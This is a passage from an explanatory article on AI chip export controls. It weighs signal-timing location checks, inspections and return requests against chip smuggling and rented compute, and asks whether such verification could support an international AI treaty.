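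The software that Nvidia announced in December 2025, now called Fleet Intelligence, was of this optional kind, so a smuggler had no reason to install it. A customer installs a program on its servers that collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors but cannot change how the chips work. The program sends the data to an online portal run by Nvidia, where the customer can see its chips grouped by location. Deccan Chronicle reported at the time that the software could also use signal timing to estimate which country a chip is in. Nvidia presented it mainly as a tool for running a data centre efficiently.

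In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical side of the Chip Security Act and had privately responded to its anti-smuggling measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a cosponsor and wants the bill to pass, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia had already announced software that estimates which country a chip is in. It is less clear exactly what the representatives thought they could do. Checking the location of cooperative customers' chips is much easier than building a system that a well-funded smuggler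 cannot fool.

On 30 November, days before Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced a wider set of export control and national security programmes (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Neoclouds (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which Faisal reports can track chips for audits by the US government. For these customers, it is therefore no longer the optional, user-controlled software that Reber had defended. The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but it would not cover a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never claims to run a cloud.

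Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, where senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang was now claiming to support it.

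In about a year and a half, Nvidia went from disputing that diversion was happening to acknowledging it, and from offering location checks as an option to requiring them for one group of customers. Unlike a law, however, Nvidia's policy does not bind other chip designers, and Nvidia can withdraw it at any time.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. "Infeasible" is hard to defend for the basic technique, given Nvidia's own software and the prototype on an H100. It is even harder to defend for the revised bill as a whole, since exporters might be able to comply through audits, which are an established practice.

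"Untested" is a fairer criticism, because the published experiments involved a few rented chips whose operators were not trying to cheat. Nobody has published a trial in which skilled attackers tried to defeat signal timing on many thousands of chips. The revised bill gives Commerce a year to consult engineers and companies before the rules take effect, but does not require such a trial.

Both sides of the debate have commercial interests in the bill. Nvidia and the other members of the association would bear the burden of complying. Some of the bill's supporters would profit from it, such as GeoComply, a Canadian company that sells location-checking technology and is best known for checking where online gamblers are.

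### Would it make chips less secure?

Reber's argument was about controls that can disable a chip. Signal timing needs no such controls, because the chip only has to respond to the landmark server, which gives the server no control over the chip. The revised bill also states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

Some risk still remains, because any new firmware can contain mistakes that a hacker could exploit, and a program that reports on a customer's servers may reveal more than their location. A chip registry would also be a valuable target, because it would show an intruder where the world's AI computing power is and who uses it. Both versions of the bill require Commerce to analyse whether later mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, and the revised version also requires it to prioritise reducing confidentiality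 and cybersecurity risks when it develops them. These precautions are reasonable, but they depend on how well Commerce carries them out.

### Would exporters lose sales?

Exporters also worry that foreign customers will reject chips that report to the United States and buy from someone else. The concern is real, because in the H20 episode China's regulator questioned Nvidia over tracking functions that Congress had only proposed. But China is a special case, since the policy aims to keep the best chips out of the country. According to Faisal, Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China last quarter. The sales at stake are mostly to other countries, where buyers may dislike being monitored but have less reason to fear American controls.

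Supporters reply that verification could increase legitimate exports. If BIS could check where chips went, it could approve larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork. Both versions of the bill ask Commerce to recommend such relaxations, but neither guarantees them. In the short run the bill could instead reduce exports, because the Congressional Budget Office expects it to increase the number of licences that BIS refuses.

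Under the revised bill, Commerce must assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are, and it may waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American companies. To grant a waiver, Commerce must also find that the mechanisms are inconsistent with national security and that its other export powers have not dealt with the foreign competition. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

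## Would it catch smuggled chips, and could it help monitor a treaty?

Location verification would probably expose some large smuggling schemes and make the rest more expensive. It would miss chips that never go online, many chips sold before the checks began, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Two 2026 studies ranked signal timing among the best ways to check where exported chips are, and one found it better value than sending inspectors. Under an international agreement on AI, timing could help confirm that declared chips are still where a country says they are, but it could not find undeclared chips or show what any chip is computing.

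### Timing or inspectors?

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares the available methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can check the result, the result is precise enough to use, cheating is hard, and the check can be done again and again. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, network clues and "mail-in inspections" all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

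The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two successful methods. For each scenario, their model estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. This result doesn't depend on one best guess, but it could still be wrong if every scenario left out something important, such as a cheap way to evade detection that smugglers have yet to discover.

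A rough calculation suggests why timing does so well. IAPS estimates that a network of landmark servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that about 230,000 chips are smuggled each year. If timing led investigators to only 1% of those, the network would cost about $5,400 for each chip found, compared with the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed's imports cost. The network would also cost little more if the number of chips doubled, whereas each additional data centre would need another inspection.

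This leaves out the cost of following up on late or missing replies. Feldgoise and his colleagues therefore want to keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for enforcement after a timing check has raised suspicion. Feldgoise expects location checks to help by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money evading the checks. He says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

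### Where the two studies differ

Avellar and Grunewald rated a similar set of methods without simulating them. They also put timing and on-site inspection in the top group, but added random return requests, which require owners to send chips to an embassy at short notice. These appear to be the "mail-in inspections" that CSET rejected.

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
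|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive | Not compared |

With return requests, BIS can detect missing chips from a small sample. If a buyer has secretly sold half of a large stock of chips, five random requests have a 97% chance of including at least one chip that was sold. If the buyer has sold a tenth, BIS needs 29 requests for a 95% chance. BIS can also use requests to check chips in a warehouse, which it cannot do with timing.

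The weakness is that the owner might send a replica, or a different chip with a forged serial number. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this and would train embassy staff to recognise fakes. They would also require the owner to use a large shipping company such as FedEx or DHL, so that the chip could not easily be sent from somewhere else. The cryptographic test they suggest for on-site inspections would make it much harder to cheat on return requests, although the embassy would need a machine that could run the chip. CSET's objection therefore looks like a reason to design the scheme carefully rather than abandon it.

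Embassies would also need secure storage and set procedures for receiving chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and keeping a reserve of chips to lend to owners while theirs are away.

The two studies largely agree on how to combine the methods. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as a continuous first check and video for periodic confirmation, and send inspectors when something looks wrong. Because BIS has few staff, they would have exporters or independent auditors do much of the work. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. CSET would initially let companies choose any method that meets its four criteria. The revised Chip Security Act is looser, since Commerce could also accept inventories or a company's own statement.

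### Would it have caught the known schemes?

The Super Micro case is a good test because the smugglers fooled both an audit and a government inspection. Suppose every server sold to Company-1 had carried timing software and BIS had kept a chip registry. The replicas in the warehouses did not work, so they could not have signed a reply. The real chips would have replied from China or, more likely, not replied at all. Thousands of chips from one buyer would have been missing from the network within weeks of delivery, while the government's inspector arrived about seven months later.

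Company-1 could have explained the silence by saying that the servers were still in storage, where chips cannot reply. If a smuggler diverts a shipment on its way to the data centre, the chips never send a suspicious reply. But few buyers would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes for seven months. If the rules set a deadline for a new chip's first reply, a company could use the storage excuse only until then. After that, BIS could send an inspector or ask for a few of the chips.

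Timing would help less with Megaspeed. Signed replies might have shown which of its chips were missing and when they stopped responding, but they would not have shown who was using the rest.

### What else does a location check miss?

Chips sold before the checks begin are another gap. Timing checks need a firmware update, which would reach these chips only if their owners installed it, and an owner in China who bought smuggled chips has a strong incentive not to. The Chip Security Act would not require owners to install it as long as the chips were not moved. Nvidia's own programme covers only part of the existing stock. Its Fleet Intelligence software monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article cites a Tech Times report that the attestation the software relies on works only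 on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would exclude H100s and H200s, which are older and exist in large numbers.

Short moves are also hard to detect. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of timing at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. If a Malaysian company passed its chips to a Chinese-controlled company across the road, the landmark servers would not detect the move.

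A correct location also doesn't show who owns the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. If their chips are in California, a location check would confirm that and not flag them.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't possess by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Japan and using them over the internet. The chips stay at the location listed on their export papers, so even a perfect location check would pass them. Renting also becomes more attractive as smuggling becomes harder.

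In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that addresses this route. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from using rented computing power to get around the limits on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application individually.

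"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. If it bought its chips for European clients and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, because it does not consider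 them the same threat to national security.

A Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, although training one large model across them would be slow and awkward. It could also rent through a front company. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but a seller who investigates and is still deceived may not have the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement.

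Checking compliance is harder here than checking location. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking customers' identities more strictly, with software that searches company records for hidden owners, and auditing how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer. They rate both methods as moderately effective, and give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. They give a high rating to three methods for checking location, but to none for checking users or uses. Location data could still help auditors decide where to look. A data centre with 500 H100s and no links to other data centres cannot exceed the threshold, while one with 20,000 easily could.

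### What would a treaty need to know?

Countries might one day agree to limit how they develop or use AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule that powerful models may be widely deployed only after an evaluation finds their risks to international security manageable. Another possible rule would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Countries would not accept such limits for long without a way to check that others were obeying them.

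Chips are a natural thing to check under an AI treaty because developing the most capable models takes thousands of them. Each side would need a reasonably complete record of how many AI chips the other had, where they were and who controlled them. It would also need evidence of what the chips were computing.

Inspectors could compare the number of chips they found in the data centres with the number declared in a chip registry. Signed, timed replies from the chips would cover the weeks or months between visits. If a government moved 5,000 declared chips to a secret site after the inspectors left, those chips would either stop replying or reply from farther away. Inspectors could then return early and ask to see them.

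### How far does the export-control case carry over?

A government evading a treaty would be a stronger adversary than a smuggler. A smuggler might be able to rent dark fibre, but a government can control the whole national network, including any landmark servers on its territory. It can also afford the laboratory work that Tee and Happel think might extract a chip's key. That work would have to be repeated for every chip, so hiding 50,000 chips would be much harder than hiding 50.

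Location would also be harder to verify for a treaty. Export controls mostly require proof that a chip is outside China, whereas a treaty would require proof that a chip in China or the United States is at a particular site. The landmark server would have to be very close to that site. A server in the same building could set a round-trip limit of 0.1 milliseconds, plus the time the chip takes to sign its reply, which would limit the chip's distance to 10 km by fibre.

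A treaty has an advantage here because the host government has agreed to let monitoring equipment in. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already keeps cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering. Inspectors could protect a landmark server in a similar way.

Trust in the hardware is a more political problem. Nvidia, an American company, puts the secret keys in its chips and vouches for them. China would have to worry that the US government could order Nvidia to produce false proofs or add hidden functions, and the H20 episode shows how seriously China takes that possibility. China would also depend on Nvidia for evidence about America's own chips.

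*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a tamper-resistant device that puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to monitor how the chip is used. The design would be open source, so engineers from both countries could examine it, but they would still need to verify that the factory had followed it. Unlike a location check, the device could also enforce rules about use, such as a limit on the computing power used in a training run.

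Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that depend on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. Attached devices could in principle monitor Chinese-made chips as well as Nvidia's, which matters because some of China's computing power comes from domestic chips without Nvidia's keys. The people-based methods don't depend on the chips at all, so an engineer could report a secret data centre even if none of its chips had ever sent a signal.

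Undeclared chips are the hardest problem for any system based on a registry. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is so uncertain that American officials could not use it to tell whether a Chinese declaration of its stock omitted several hundred thousand chips. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald say this was partly because its early inspections concentrated on particular facilities. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

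The methods would also become available at different times. Avellar and Grunewald consider only measures that could be in place within about a year, including signal timing. The tamper-resistant device would take longer, since engineers must finish designing it and manufacturers must then build it into new chips. Baker and colleagues say some of the technologies in their six layers do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

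Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test the methods before a treaty depends on them. Running the system on exported chips would show how often honest data centres fail a check and whether a registry stays accurate as chips break or change hands. It would reveal less about how governments would behave under a treaty, because the United States would be checking other countries' chips without opening its own data centres to anyone.
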